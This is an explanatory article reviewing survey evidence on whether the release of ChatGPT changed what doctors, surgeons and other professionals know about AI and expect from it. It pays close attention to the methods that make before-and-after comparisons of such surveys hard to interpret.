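# Did the release of generative AI change what professionals know about AI and expect from it?

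## What happened in late 2022, and what would count as a change in professional views?

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, images, sound or code on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), which developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Before its release, most professionals had met AI as specialist software or in forecasts about their field. Afterwards, anyone with a web browser could type a question and read an answer. Surveys are the main way to find out whether this changed what doctors, lawyers, teachers, politicians and others know about AI and expect from it. They are easy to misread because much else changed in the same years and because different people often answered before and after the release.

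### AI before and after November 2022

To most professions, AI before 2022 meant software that engineers had trained for one task. In medicine the task was usually to find something in an image. A program trained on a large collection of labelled scans could flag a likely lesion on a new one, but it could not summarise the patient's notes or draft a letter to the family doctor. A hospital had to buy such a program and connect it to its imaging system, so doctors at hospitals that had not done this had little chance to try one. *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, which surveyed German doctors from February 2021 to January 2022, presented AI to them mainly as pattern recognition for diagnosis.

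OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" that required no installation. People used it by typing in ordinary language and could ask follow-up questions. To make the model conversational, OpenAI's trainers first wrote sample dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative answers by quality, and the company used those rankings to steer the model towards the kind of answer people preferred. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible-sounding answers that were wrong or made no sense, and that slightly rewording a question could turn a refusal into a correct answer. Trying ChatGPT that December could therefore have either raised or lowered a lawyer's or doctor's expectations of AI.

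OpenAI's own staff expected a modest audience. Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that Willison (2023) posted on his blog. The tool reached one million users within five days and more than 100 million by early February 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later gave figures of 100 million weekly users for 2023 and more than 800 million for October 2025 (Tech.eu, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*, 2025). The market intelligence firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had one billion monthly users in May 2026 (Gulf News, *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*). The latest company figure is more than 1.2 billion weekly users, from a Chinese news brief of 3 December 2026 that cites Bloomberg (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过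 1 亿*). These figures count all users, for any purpose, and don't show how many were professionals at work.

At the end of 2026 such systems write software, operate computers and work as agents, pursuing a goal through many steps with little supervision. In September, Friar (2026) reported in *The Work Now Within Reach* that one of OpenAI's internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open in mathematics for roughly 90 years.

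### Awareness, expectations and engagement

A claim that "professionals changed their views on AI" can refer to a change in awareness, expectations or engagement. Awareness is what a person has heard of or says they know about AI, and it is self-reported rather than tested. Expectations are what a person thinks AI will do to their work or field, how soon, and whether the effect will be good or bad. Engagement is what a person does about AI, such as using it, taking a course or joining research on it.

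The publisher Elsevier measured all of these in a survey of researchers and clinicians in about early 2024, published as *The current AI landscape*. For awareness, it asked, "To what extent are you familiar with AI (including GenAI)?" For expectations, it asked what level of impact people thought AI would have on their area of work in the near future. For engagement, it asked whether they had used an AI product, or an AI feature of a product they already used regularly. The survey found that 96% had heard of AI. Of those, 72% expected it to have a transformative or significant impact on their work, but only 54% had used it at all and 31% had used it for work. So at least four in ten of those who had heard of AI expected it to have a large effect on their work but had never used it for work.

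Elsevier counted 11% of respondents as "very familiar" with AI, which meant they had used it a lot. The figure therefore partly measures use rather than awareness, and it could rise from one year to the next without anyone learning more about how AI works.

Professionals can also use AI without understanding it. *Surgeons’ Awareness, Expectations, and Involvement with Artificial Intelligence* (Arboit, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that 72.4% of the surgeons surveyed in 2024 had used generative AI tools. Across its 2021 and 2024 surveys, an average of 73.0% struggled with basic concepts such as machine learning. A surgeon may use ChatGPT every day and be unable to say what machine learning is, because typing a question takes no knowledge of how the model arrives at its answer.

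### What a difference between two surveys contains

Suppose that in 2021 a survey finds 30% of a profession expecting AI to be part of their daily work within five years, and that in 2024 another finds 50%. (The numbers are invented.) It is tempting to credit the extra 20 points to ChatGPT. But the difference is a sum:

observed difference = effect of generative AI + change that was coming anyway + difference in who answered + difference in what was asked + chance

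Any of these parts can be negative, so a survey may find no difference if something else cancelled out a real effect.

The effect of generative AI is the difference between what people answered in 2024 and what they would have answered that year if nobody had released it. Nobody can observe the second set of answers, called the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it, usually from the trend before the release or from people whom the release affected less. Answers would have changed somewhat anyway, because specialist AI products were improving and younger people were entering each profession. Anything other than generative AI that differed before and after the release and could have changed the answers is a confound.

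Survey results can differ because different people answered, not only because views changed. Many surveys of professionals use non-probability samples, in which respondents volunteer through a mailing list or a conference instead of being drawn at random. The German survey of doctors recruited this way, partly through radiology and cancer organisations. People who volunteer for a survey about AI are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues are, and the size of that bias may change once AI is in the news every day. When the source of respondents changes, researchers can check whether this affected the results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues, whereas the previous round, in 2022, had drawn on two. Respondents from the original two venues held opinions very similar to those of the full sample. This makes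 the change of sample a less likely explanation for differences between the rounds, but it does not show whether the people who replied were typical.

A survey question can change in meaning even when its wording stays the same. "Within five years" meant by 2026 in a 2021 survey and by 2029 in a 2024 survey. Someone who has always believed that AI will arrive in 2028 should therefore answer no in the first survey and yes in the second, without having changed their mind. The meaning of "AI" can change too. A doctor may have pictured lesion-marking software in 2021 and a chatbot in 2024. That shift could count as part of the effect of generative AI, since ChatGPT helped cause it, or as a change in the question. Either way, answers can change even if no doctor has revised their opinion of lesion-marking software.

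Chance is the only part with a standard formula. For two independent random samples of sizes n₁ and n₂, in which shares p₁ and p₂ give a certain answer, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With 1,500 people in each survey and answers near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between the surveys is about 3.6 percentage points. With 100 people in each, it is about 14 points, so chance alone could produce most of the hypothetical 20-point rise. The formula assumes random samples and doesn't account for the other parts of the sum.

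### Four kinds of evidence

The strongest evidence comes from panel surveys, in which researchers question the same people before and after the release. *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes one such survey of the general public. A Danish team asked residents of one region in spring 2022 whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks, and asked them again in 2024. Because researchers compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones, differences in who responded can affect the result only through people who drop out. A panel also shows changes that cancel out in the totals, such as when a fifth of respondents become more hopeful and another fifth more worried. A panel alone cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of everything else that happened between the two dates. Its participants may also be unrepresentative.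 The Danish participants had volunteered for further studies, and about half of the original group had been deliberately drawn from people with diabetes.

A repeated cross-sectional survey puts the same questions to different people in each wave, or round, so it shows change in a group but not in a person. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared representative samples of the Swiss population, 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. Acceptance of AI fell in four of seven decision-making scenarios, which suggests that familiarity does not always lead to approval. Good sampling kept differences between the two groups of respondents small, and such a survey can describe a whole population better than a panel of volunteers can. However, other events during the eighteen months between surveys could also have affected the results.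 Lumley (2022), a professor of biostatistics at the University of Auckland, considers repeating questions a much better way to detect change than asking people whether their opinion has changed, but notes that it can conflict with asking the best question. For example, a questionnaire about AI from 2021 may leave out most of what matters in 2024, but rewriting it would break the comparison.

Surveys that began after the release are more common but give weaker evidence of change, because they have no earlier measurement for comparison. Elsevier described its own survey as setting a baseline, but also pointed to signs of an upward trend. Its 2022 report found that 8% of respondents used AI extensively in their research, and the later survey found that 37% of researchers had used AI tools for a work-related purpose. Extensive use in research and any use for work are different measures, so the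 gap between the two percentages does not show how much use grew. A single later survey is enough to show a rise in ChatGPT use, because nobody outside OpenAI's circle of testers could have used it before November 2022 and the earlier figure is effectively zero. Awareness of AI in general and expectations of it had no such starting point.

People's recollection of having changed their minds is the weakest evidence. In February 2024 Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells reference software to hospitals, commissioned an online survey of 100 US doctors. Wolters Kluwer (2024) announced that 68% had changed their views over the past year and were now more likely to think generative AI would benefit healthcare. Fox, in *Doctors are getting on board with genAI, survey shows*, reported that nearly 70% had changed their views and were now enthusiastic, which is a stronger claim than the doctors made.

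All 100 worked in large hospitals or health systems and already used a clinical decision support tool. Wolters Kluwer sells such tools and was testing a generative version of its own at the time. Even if the 100 had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 68% would be about nine points either way. A more serious problem is that the survey was done only once, in 2024, so there are no 2023 answers for comparison.

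In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) found that many people who are asked whether their views have changed instead express their present opinion, which is called response substitution. In one experiment, people read about a Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Among Democrats, 87% said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. But when compared with a randomly assigned group that read the same profile without the accusation, support hardly differed among Democrats and was about two points lower on a seven-point scale among Republicans. Across a series of such tests, letting people state their present view first cut the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* later corrected two numbers in the paper but none of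 its conclusions.

Graham and Coppock also cite long-term studies in which people remembered their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were, so relying on memory can hide real change as well as suggest change that never happened. They recommend asking people for their present view first, and then for the answer they would have given without the information in question. This reduced the bias but did not remove it, because people also guess wrongly about what they would have said. Wolters Kluwer's doctors might have said they had changed their minds simply because they liked generative AI in February 2024, even if they had liked it from the start.

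## What did professionals know and expect of AI before ChatGPT?

Researchers were surveying doctors about AI at least five years before ChatGPT. Their results supply the earlier measurement that many later surveys lack.

*Physician Confidence in Artificial Intelligence* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 669 Korean doctors and medical students in May 2017. Only 6.0% agreed that they had good familiarity with AI. Yet 83.4% agreed that it had useful applications in medicine, and 44% that it was better at diagnosis than an experienced human doctor. AlphaGo, an AI program, had recently caused a stir in Korea by beating a professional player of the board game Go, which may have contributed to these expectations. Nearly all the respondents had studied at one medical college or worked at its hospitals, and only about 22% of those invited replied, so the percentages may not hold for Korean doctors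 generally.

The same survey asked whether AI could replace respondents in their jobs. About 35% agreed, 32% disagreed and 33% neither agreed nor disagreed. Oh and colleagues concluded that most physicians believed AI would not replace them, but fewer than a third had disagreed that it could.

### Radiologists and other image specialists in 2019

Much of medical AI was software for reading images, so radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, had more reason than most to hold an opinion about it. *An international survey on AI in radiology* (Huisman, Ranschaert and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,041 radiologists and residents (doctors training in the specialty) in 54 countries, most of them European, between April and July 2019. In a second paper on the same survey, Huisman and colleagues (2021) reported that 82% expected AI to noticeably change radiology within ten years, including 35%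 who expected this within five. When asked about AI's longer-term role, 78% chose second reader, checking scans alongside a human, while 47% chose partial replacement of radiologists and 3% chose full replacement.

In the survey's headline measure of attitudes, 48% of respondents were "open and proactive" towards AI. This required a yes to all four questions, and "maybe" counted as no. Agreement with each question was higher, as 85% were willing to use AI software with patients, 79% thought radiologists should lead its development, 75% planned to learn about it even if nobody required them to, and 70% were interested in building an algorithm with computer scientists.

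The survey's measure of fear was just as broad. Huisman and colleagues classed 38% of respondents as fearing replacement, but 13% thought the diagnostic radiologist's job was in danger and the other 25% answered "maybe". Most of the 38% expected their role to change but not disappear. In the whole sample, 42 people (4%) suspected that AI would replace radiologists completely.

Fear also varied with how much people said they knew about AI. The paper reports this variation as adjusted odds ratios. The odds of being afraid are the share of people who are afraid divided by the share who are not. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so a value of 1 means no difference. "Adjusted" means the statistical model accounted for differences in age, gender, region and other characteristics.

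- Basic knowledge of AI went with more fear (adjusted odds ratio 1.56, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.21).
- Intermediate knowledge went with less (0.40, interval 0.20 to 0.80).
- So did advanced knowledge (0.43, interval 0.21 to 0.90).

If 38% of a comparison group were afraid, an odds ratio of 1.56 would correspond to about 49% being afraid, and an odds ratio of 0.40 to about 20%.

Huisman and colleagues recommend more training in AI, partly because of this pattern. Training might well reduce fear, but a survey taken at one time cannot show that, because radiologists who weren't worried to begin with may have been the ones who chose to study AI. Attitudes also did not improve steadily with knowledge. Radiologists who had only heard of AI tended to view it more positively, while those with basic knowledge tended to view it less positively. If ChatGPT later moved many professionals from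 having heard of AI to knowing a little about it, these results give no reason to expect that their fears eased.

Another survey from the same year found that more clinicians expected AI to affect their field soon. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) questioned 632 eye doctors, skin doctors, radiologists and radiation oncologists in Australia and New Zealand between June and August 2019. It found that 71.0% expected AI to improve their field and 60% expected a noticeable impact within five years, against 35% in the international radiology survey. Much of that 25-point gap could come from who answered, since nearly half of the Australasian respondents were eye doctors, who used AI more than the others did. The answer options also differed, because the radiology survey's shortest period was "less than five years", while the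 Australasian figure included exactly five years, which is a natural rough guess. If the surveys had been run five years apart, the gap could easily have been mistaken for a change in expectations.

Of the specialists Scheetz and colleagues surveyed, 80.9% said they had never used AI in their clinical work. Some may have used it without knowing, because manufacturers build algorithms into imaging equipment.

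### General practitioners and psychiatrists on being replaced

Researchers asked family doctors and psychiatrists, who spend much of their time talking to patients, more directly about replacement. For *Computerization and the future of primary care*, Blease, Bernstein and colleagues (2018) invited a random selection of British general practitioners (GPs) to take a survey in June 2018, using an online network to which 87% of the country's GPs belonged. Of those invited, 720 (49%) replied, a far higher response rate than in the surveys of specialists. The GPs judged whether future technology could ever "fully replace and not merely aid" doctors at six tasks, performing each at least as well as the average GP.

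The GPs' answers depended heavily on the task. Most thought technology was unlikely to fully replace GPs in empathic care (94%), diagnosis (68%), referrals (61%), or treatment planning (61%). But 80% thought full replacement likely for documentation, such as updating medical records, and 53% thought it likely for prognosis. GPs who expected replacement at a task also estimated when it would become possible. Based on those estimates, about 64% of all the GPs expected technology to be able to take over documentation within ten years, compared with 11% for diagnosis.

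The GPs expressed similar views in their written comments. Many regarded empathy and communication as exclusively human abilities and thought that clinical reasoning needed a doctor's judgement, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Primary Care* (2019). They also hoped that technology would reduce their administrative work. The idea that a machine might write the notes was therefore already familiar to GPs more than four years before ChatGPT, so if a later survey finds doctors hopeful about AI for paperwork, that hope is not necessarily new.

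The main question was whether technology would *ever* be able to replace doctors. This makes later comparisons easier than a phrase like "within five years", which covers a different period each time the question is asked. The researchers chose the word "technology" because some doctors might not know the term "machine learning", but its weakness is that it leaves unclear what the GPs had in mind.

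For *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Psychiatry* (2019), Doraiswamy, Blease and Bodner gave a version of the questionnaire to 791 psychiatrists in 22 countries. Only 3.8% thought AI would make their jobs obsolete within 25 years. Another 47% expected substantial change, and about 49% expected little or none. While 36% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, 25% thought they would not and 40% were uncertain.

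Whether psychiatrists or GPs expected more of machines depends on how the answers are counted. In diagnosis, 54% of psychiatrists thought replacement by machines was likely, compared with 32% of GPs. But the GPs had four possible answers and the psychiatrists had six, including "somewhat likely", which Doraiswamy and colleagues counted as likely. Only 26% of the psychiatrists chose "likely" or "extremely likely", less than the GPs' 32%. An extra answer option could also reverse a comparison between years.

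### Students and Saudi radiology staff

Medical and dental students were more enthusiastic. Bisdas, Topriceanu and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, surveyed 3,133 of them in 63 countries during 2020. Most (83.9%) expected AI to revolutionise medicine and dentistry, and 72.2% saw it as a partner rather than a competitor. But when they picked concerns from a list, 61.9% chose less human contact with patients and 38.6% chose job replacement. About 16% agreed that machines would replace all physicians in the foreseeable future.

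Bisdas and colleagues recruited mainly through Facebook advertisements, with help from student volunteers, and four in five respondents considered themselves tech-savvy, which probably raised the figures. Some of the surveyed students who were in their final years in 2020 would have been working as junior doctors by 2024. A survey of doctors that year could therefore have found more optimism simply because these new doctors were already optimistic as students.

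*Radiology Community Attitude in Saudi Arabia about the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Alelyani, Alamri and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 714 radiologists, technologists, technicians and students in 2019 and 2020. It reports that 89% thought AI would never replace radiologists, but the wording of the question doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Respondents agreed with a statement that AI "cannot dispense with the role of physician and radiologist" but does change how they work. Someone who cared mainly about the second claim could agree without ruling out replacement for ever. Asked separately whether AI would threaten some radiological professions, 43.7% said yes.

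In a survey of people in radiology by Alelyani and colleagues, 61.2% had read or heard about AI's role in the field, and 63.4% said their knowledge of AI came from the media. The researchers counted "neutral" answers as disagreement, so the exact number who hadn't heard of AI's role is uncertain. A later survey that left out neutral answers would show higher awareness even if nobody had learned anything.

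### Journalists

Outside medicine, *New powers, new responsibilities* (Beckett, 2019) surveyed 71 news organisations in 32 countries about their understanding and use of AI and its potential and risks. Fewer than 40% had an AI strategy. In the preface, Beckett expected that machines would soon do much routine journalism and give reporters new abilities. GPs had similar hopes for automated paperwork. The respondents were journalists who already worked with AI, so the survey probably overstates what an ordinary reporter knew. *Survey reveals global newsroom adoption of AI at early stage* (Tobitt, 2023) reported that when researchers repeated the survey in 2023, about four in ten organisations had not greatly changed their approach since 2019.

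### How much room was left for a rise?

In several of these surveys, most people already expected AI to matter, while few claimed to know much about it.

| Respondents | Expected AI to matter | Rated their own knowledge highly |
|---|---|---|
| Korean doctors and medical students, 2017 | 83.4% thought it useful in medicine | 6.0% had good familiarity |
| Radiologists and residents, 54 countries, 2019 | 82% expected noticeable change within ten years | 16% had advanced knowledge or worked on AI research |
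| Image specialists, Australia and New Zealand, 2019 | 71.0% expected it to improve their field | 5.5% had excellent knowledge compared with their peers |
| Medical and dental students, 63 countries, 2020 | 83.9% expected it to revolutionise their field | 24% had a great or very great basic understanding |

The high figures in the middle column leave little room for a later rise, which is known as a ceiling effect. Since 83.9% of students already agreed that AI would revolutionise medicine, the figure could have risen by only 16 points even if ChatGPT had convinced all the others. Opinions may also strengthen without changing the total. About half of the students who agreed did so only "somewhat", and if all of them had later come to agree strongly, the total would still have been 83.9%. Researchers have to report each answer separately to detect such a shift.

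Attitudes in the radiology survey may have been so positive partly because of who replied. Fewer than 4% of the members of the three national societies that emailed the survey took part, and Huisman and colleagues thought the true share with a positive attitude was probably lower. Radiologists as a whole may have had more room to become enthusiastic than the sample suggests.

The ceiling also applies only to questions about whether AI would be important or useful. Just 3.8% of psychiatrists and 3% of radiologists expected complete replacement, so those figures could have risen a great deal. A later survey might therefore find a large change in whether doctors think AI could do their job, even if it finds no change in whether they think AI will matter.

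Research on medical students offers a rough check on this. *Medical Students’ Attitudes, Perceptions, and Self-Reported Familiarity With AI in Health Care* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 96 surveys. The average share of students with a positive attitude was 77.7% in surveys published before 2023 and 76.8% in those published since. The share who said they were familiar with AI rose from 45.6% to 66.4%. The share concerned that AI would replace physicians went from 31.4% to 41.9%, but chance could explain that difference. These results fit the idea that attitudes were already about as positive as they were likely to get, while knowledge had plenty of room to grow.

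This evidence is weak, though. Only 14 of the surveys appeared before 2023, and some published later may have collected their answers before ChatGPT existed. Results also varied so widely that Zhang and colleagues would expect anywhere from 42% to 98% of respondents in a new setting to have a positive attitude. They rated the certainty of all their pooled estimates as very low. The surveys had also shifted from AI in general toward ChatGPT and similar systems, which students had used. Familiarity averaged 77.4% in surveys about these systems and 60.9% in surveys about AI in general, so the change of subject may explain some of the rise.

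Self-rated knowledge is a difficult baseline for other reasons. In a separate survey of 270 radiologists and residents in early 2019, cited by Huisman and colleagues, 73% were classed as having insufficient knowledge of AI. In their own survey a few months later, only about a quarter placed themselves below "basic". The Australasian specialists rated themselves against their peers, which makes the question almost useless for measuring change over time, because the typical specialist could still have answered "average" in 2024 even if everyone's knowledge had doubled.

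## What changed among surgeons between 2021 and 2024?

Arboit and colleagues surveyed surgeons around the world in 2021 and 2024 to compare their views of AI before and after ChatGPT's release. The share who knew of courses on AI tripled, and the share who expected AI to become part of surgery within five years rose from about a third to more than half. Surgeons' familiarity with basic AI concepts did not improve. The researchers concluded that the rise of generative AI had "very likely influenced" the shift. But they recruited the two groups differently, and one of their main questions covered a later period in the 2024 survey than in the 2021 survey.

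### Who answered

The first survey ran from April to November 2021. The researchers sent it to the mailing list of IRCAD, a surgical training institute in Strasbourg, and WebSurg, a website that teaches surgery, before an IRCAD webinar called "AI & Surgery". The second ran from June to September 2024. They distributed it through the smartphone app for the annual congress of the European Association for Endoscopic Surgery (EAES), whose field is operating with a camera inside the body. They also promoted both surveys on WebSurg and social media, so some respondents may have had no connection with the webinar or the congress.

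Of the 671 people who replied, the researchers excluded those who were neither doctors nor medical students, and analysed 496 responses from 2021 and 148 from 2024. Across both years, about 81% were men, 69% were general surgeons and 53% were senior surgeons with more than ten years' experience. The two groups differed significantly only in research experience. In 2021, 13.9% had once done research but no longer did, compared with 27.7% in 2024. Arboit and colleagues defend the comparison by pointing to how similar the groups were, but two groups of the same age and specialty can still differ in how much they care about AI, which matters more here.

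The questionnaire also grew from 35 questions to 54. Eleven of the new questions were about ethics, which the 2021 survey had left out.

### Awareness of courses and of concepts

The share of surgeons who knew of AI courses rose from 14.5% to 44.6%, a difference of 30.1 percentage points. The formula for the margin of error shows how much of this could be chance:

1. For 2021, 0.145 × 0.855 ÷ 496 = 0.00025.
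2. For 2024, 0.446 × 0.554 ÷ 148 = 0.00167.
3. The two add up to 0.00192, and the square root of that is 0.0438.
4. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.086, or 8.6 percentage points.

The 95% interval therefore runs from 21.5 to 38.7 points, and chance is very unlikely to explain the rise. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small 2024 group. Even if many thousands of surgeons had answered in 2021, the margin would still have been about 8 points either way.

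The table applies the same formula to other percentages from Arboit and colleagues. The formula assumes that the respondents were randomly sampled, which they were not.

| Share of surgeons who | 2021 | 2024 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of AI courses | 14.5% | 44.6% | +30.1 (21.5 to 38.7) |
| Had attended an AI course | 12.9% | 23.0% | +10.1 (2.7 to 17.5) |
| Expected AI in surgery in under five years | 32.1% | 55.4% | +23.3 (14.3 to 32.3) |
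| Had moderate familiarity with AI concepts | 36.5% | 25.7% | −10.8 (−19.0 to −2.6) |
| Were interested in AI education | 92.5% | 91.2% | −1.3 (−6.4 to 3.8) |

The fourth row seems to show that familiarity fell, but the paper describes it as static because the change was not statistically significant after correction. The researchers tested many differences at once, and some of those would look significant by chance, so they used a Bonferroni correction, which in effect multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed. The corrected p-value was 0.087, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. "Moderate" is also a middle category, so surgeons who left it could have gone up or down. The results don't show that familiarity rose, and they leave open whether it fell.

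Surgeons were no more aware in 2024 than in 2021 of the researchers who build AI for surgery. These researchers work in surgical data science, which analyses operating-room video and other surgical data. The share of respondents who did not know about this research community was 55.2% in 2021 and 61.5% in 2024, a difference that chance could explain. Yet the 2024 respondents were much more likely to have heard of an AI course. That would make sense if the news that reached them was about AI in general. When surgeons suggested places to learn, they named general online course platforms such as Coursera and Udemy as well as surgical associations.

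### Engagement: courses, chatbots and research

Course attendance rose much less than awareness of courses. If everyone who had attended a course also said they knew of one, 1.6% of the surgeons surveyed in 2021 knew of a course but had not taken one, compared with 21.6% in 2024. Growth in this group would account for about 20 of the 30 points by which awareness rose.

Attendance would probably have risen somewhat even without ChatGPT. A surgeon who took a course in 2019 still counts as having attended one in every later survey, so the total tends to grow even if the number of new students stays the same each year.

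Surgeons had no such history with generative AI. Of those surveyed in 2024, 60.5% reported using ChatGPT, and 72.4% had used some generative AI tool. The margin of error on the 72.4% is about seven points either way, so use had become common even at the low end.

*Awareness and use of generative AI-powered tools* (Cei, Rivero Belenchón and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how quickly this happened. It reports surveys of people working in urology in April and May 2023, and again a year later. The share who had used a chatbot for academic tasks rose from 52.4% to 86%, so uptake continued well after the first months following ChatGPT's release. Some clinical uses became less common. The share using chatbots to help decide on treatment fell from 31.0% to 18.6%, and the share using them for follow-up care fell from 21.4% to 10.1%. Only 129 people answered the second survey, and they may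 have differed from the first group. Even so, the results suggest that use can rise for some tasks while falling for others. Some urologists may have tried a chatbot on a clinical question in 2023 and decided against doing it again.

A year after the second survey of surgeons, Lünse, Wisotzky and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and chatbots in general surgery*, surveyed 323 surgeons at university hospitals in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Between June and September 2025, 28.2% reported using AI regularly and 58.5% occasionally. The share who used chatbots is less clear because two questions gave inconsistent results. When asked in which areas they had used AI, 62.8% selected chatbots and language models, but when asked which chatbots they used, only 12.7% answered that they used none. Chatbot use was therefore either lower than the 72.4% of 2024 or considerably higher,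 depending on the question. The response rate was only 8.7%, and Lünse and colleagues acknowledge that surgeons interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

Their respondents had not become confident about AI. In 2025, 41.5% rated their own knowledge as basic and 39.9% as average. *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (Pecqueux, Riediger and colleagues, 2022) reported similar figures from a 2021 survey of German surgeons, in which 37.3% rated their knowledge as rudimentary or below average and 41.6% as average. Like the Australasian question, the 2021 question had the weakness of asking surgeons to rate themselves against their peers. Still, the result agrees with Arboit and colleagues' finding that familiarity with AI stayed flat.

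Averaged across the 2021 and 2024 surveys, 20.5% of the surgeons who responded were involved in AI research, and another 33.9% were interested in starting. The share involved in research is probably far higher than in the profession at large, which suggests that both surveys attracted AI enthusiasts.

### "Within five years" in 2021 and in 2024

Nearly all the surgeons in both surveys, 94.8% on average, believed that AI would be integrated into surgery. The share expecting this in less than five years rose from 32.1% in 2021 to 55.4% in 2024. This rise could have occurred even if surgeons had not brought their forecasts forward, because a date more than five years away in 2021 may have been less than five years away by 2024.

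This happens because the time window moves. For a surgeon who expected integration in 2028, it was seven years away in 2021 and four in 2024. Anyone who expected it between about 2026 and 2029 would have moved into the "less than five years" group in the same way.

For the passage of time alone to explain the whole rise, 23.3% of surgeons in 2021 would need to have expected integration in those three years. The German survey suggests this is quite possible. Pecqueux and colleagues found that 21% of surgeons expected AI to have a significant influence on their specialty within one to five years, and 47.2% within five to ten. If the second group's forecasts were spread evenly over the five years, about 9.4% of surgeons expected the change in each year, or about 28% over three years. The share expecting AI within five years would then have risen from 21% in 2021 to about 49% in 2024 even if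 no surgeon had changed their mind.

However, some surgeons may not have a date in mind. They may feel that AI is "about ten years away" and would say so in whatever year they were asked. For them, a switch to "less than five years" would be a real change of opinion. The moving window could therefore account for all of the rise, some of it or very little, depending on how surgeons arrive at their answers. Asking them to name a calendar year would have avoided the problem.

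### Paperwork up, automated surgery down

Expectations of what AI would do are easier to compare, because these questions had no five-year limit. On a scale from 1 to 6, the surgeons rated their interest in seeing various applications put into practice. Average interest in AI for administrative tasks rose from 3.98 to 4.61, while interest in surgical automation fell from 3.75 to 3.35. Interest in surgical vision, which means helping surgeons see better during an operation, rose from 4.92 to 5.19 and remained well above both.

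A similar pattern appeared when surgeons rated AI's likely impact on each stage of care, this time on a scale of 1 to 4. The rating for hospital management rose from 2.85 to 3.25, while the rating for the operation itself fell from 2.93 to 2.64. Preoperative care was rated highest in both years.

Surgeons hoped AI would reduce paperwork and were cautious about robots before ChatGPT was released. In 2021, German surgeons ranked less time spent on monotonous tasks as the second-greatest potential advantage of AI, after more accurate diagnosis. In March 2021, Voskens, Abbing and colleagues asked Dutch surgeons whether they would let a fully autonomous robot operate on their own gallbladder, and 78% said no (*A nationwide survey on the perceptions of general surgeons on artificial intelligence*, 2022). By 2024, the strength of these views had changed. Surgeons were still interested in reducing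 paperwork in the 2025 survey by Lünse and colleagues, where 94.4% expected AI to simplify documentation, while only 35.6% picked the operation itself as a promising area for AI in the near future.

Other opinions barely moved. About 14% of surgeons worried about losing jobs to AI in both years. With samples of this size, the margin of error on that comparison is more than six points, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed. Most surgeons preferred a more accurate tool for telling benign tumours from malignant ones over a less accurate one that could explain its answer (61.7% in 2021 and 58.1% in 2024). More than 90% wanted to learn about AI in both surveys, so there was almost no room for an increase.

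### Ethics, which only the 2024 survey covered

In 2024, 87.2% of the surgeons considered ethical questions about AI important, and 52.5% were significantly concerned about them. The most common concern was accountability and transparency, at 62.7%. (The abstract of the paper attaches the 87.2% to accountability and transparency, but the results section does not.)

Arboit and colleagues write that ethical concerns gained prominence in 2024. They have no earlier figures to support this, because they left ethics out of their 2021 questionnaire, reasoning that few people yet saw it as a significant issue. Other surveys from 2021 found that surgeons were already concerned about ethics, though the concern may have grown by 2024. Accountability was the leading concern among the Dutch surgeons in March 2021, chosen by 50.5%, ahead of loss of autonomy (46.6%) and the risk of bias (43.5%). The German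 surgeons' leading concern was legal and ethical liability when something goes wrong.

### Did the webinar hide a larger change?

People who sign up for a webinar on AI and surgery tend to be interested in AI already. Arboit and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say it applied particularly to 2021. If it inflated awareness and enthusiasm in the first survey, the true starting point was lower and the true rise was larger than they found.

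Surveys that recruited surgeons in other ways in the same year provide a check on the international survey's webinar sample. Voskens and colleagues emailed the members of the Dutch surgeons' association, and 313 of 1,832 replied. Of these, 69% wanted further education in AI, compared with 92.5% in the international survey that year. The German researchers emailed surgeons at a list of hospitals and got 147 complete responses from the 357 they contacted. In that survey, 21% expected AI to have an influence within five years, compared with 32.1% internationally. Recruiting through a webinar would produce differences in this direction, but the surveys also differed in their questions and countries. Fear of being replaced was higher in the international survey, at about 14% compared with 6.7% in the Netherlands, so the webinar's audience was not more relaxed about AI in every respect.

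If the Dutch figure is closer to the truth, the flat result for interest in AI education is weak evidence that interest stayed the same. Interest among ordinary surgeons could have risen from about 70% to 90% between the surveys, and a comparison that started at 92.5% would not have shown the increase.

The effect of recruiting through a webinar is less certain for forecasts about timing. In 2021, surgeons who said they had studied AI tended to expect its integration later than others did, while those who understood papers about AI tended to expect it sooner, though both correlations were weak (−0.19 and 0.12). An audience with more of both groups could have made the average forecast earlier or later.

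The congress may also have introduced a bias in the opposite direction, because the surgeons who received the survey through its app were at an event that offered AI education. According to *CLASSICA Features at EAES Maastricht 2024* (2024), an announcement by Arctur, a technology company whose staff lectured there, the EAES congress opened on 11 June with a course that covered surgery and AI, including legal liability, and held an "AI Masterclass" on 14 June. Some surgeons could have learned from the programme that AI courses existed, and a few may have attended their first one that week.

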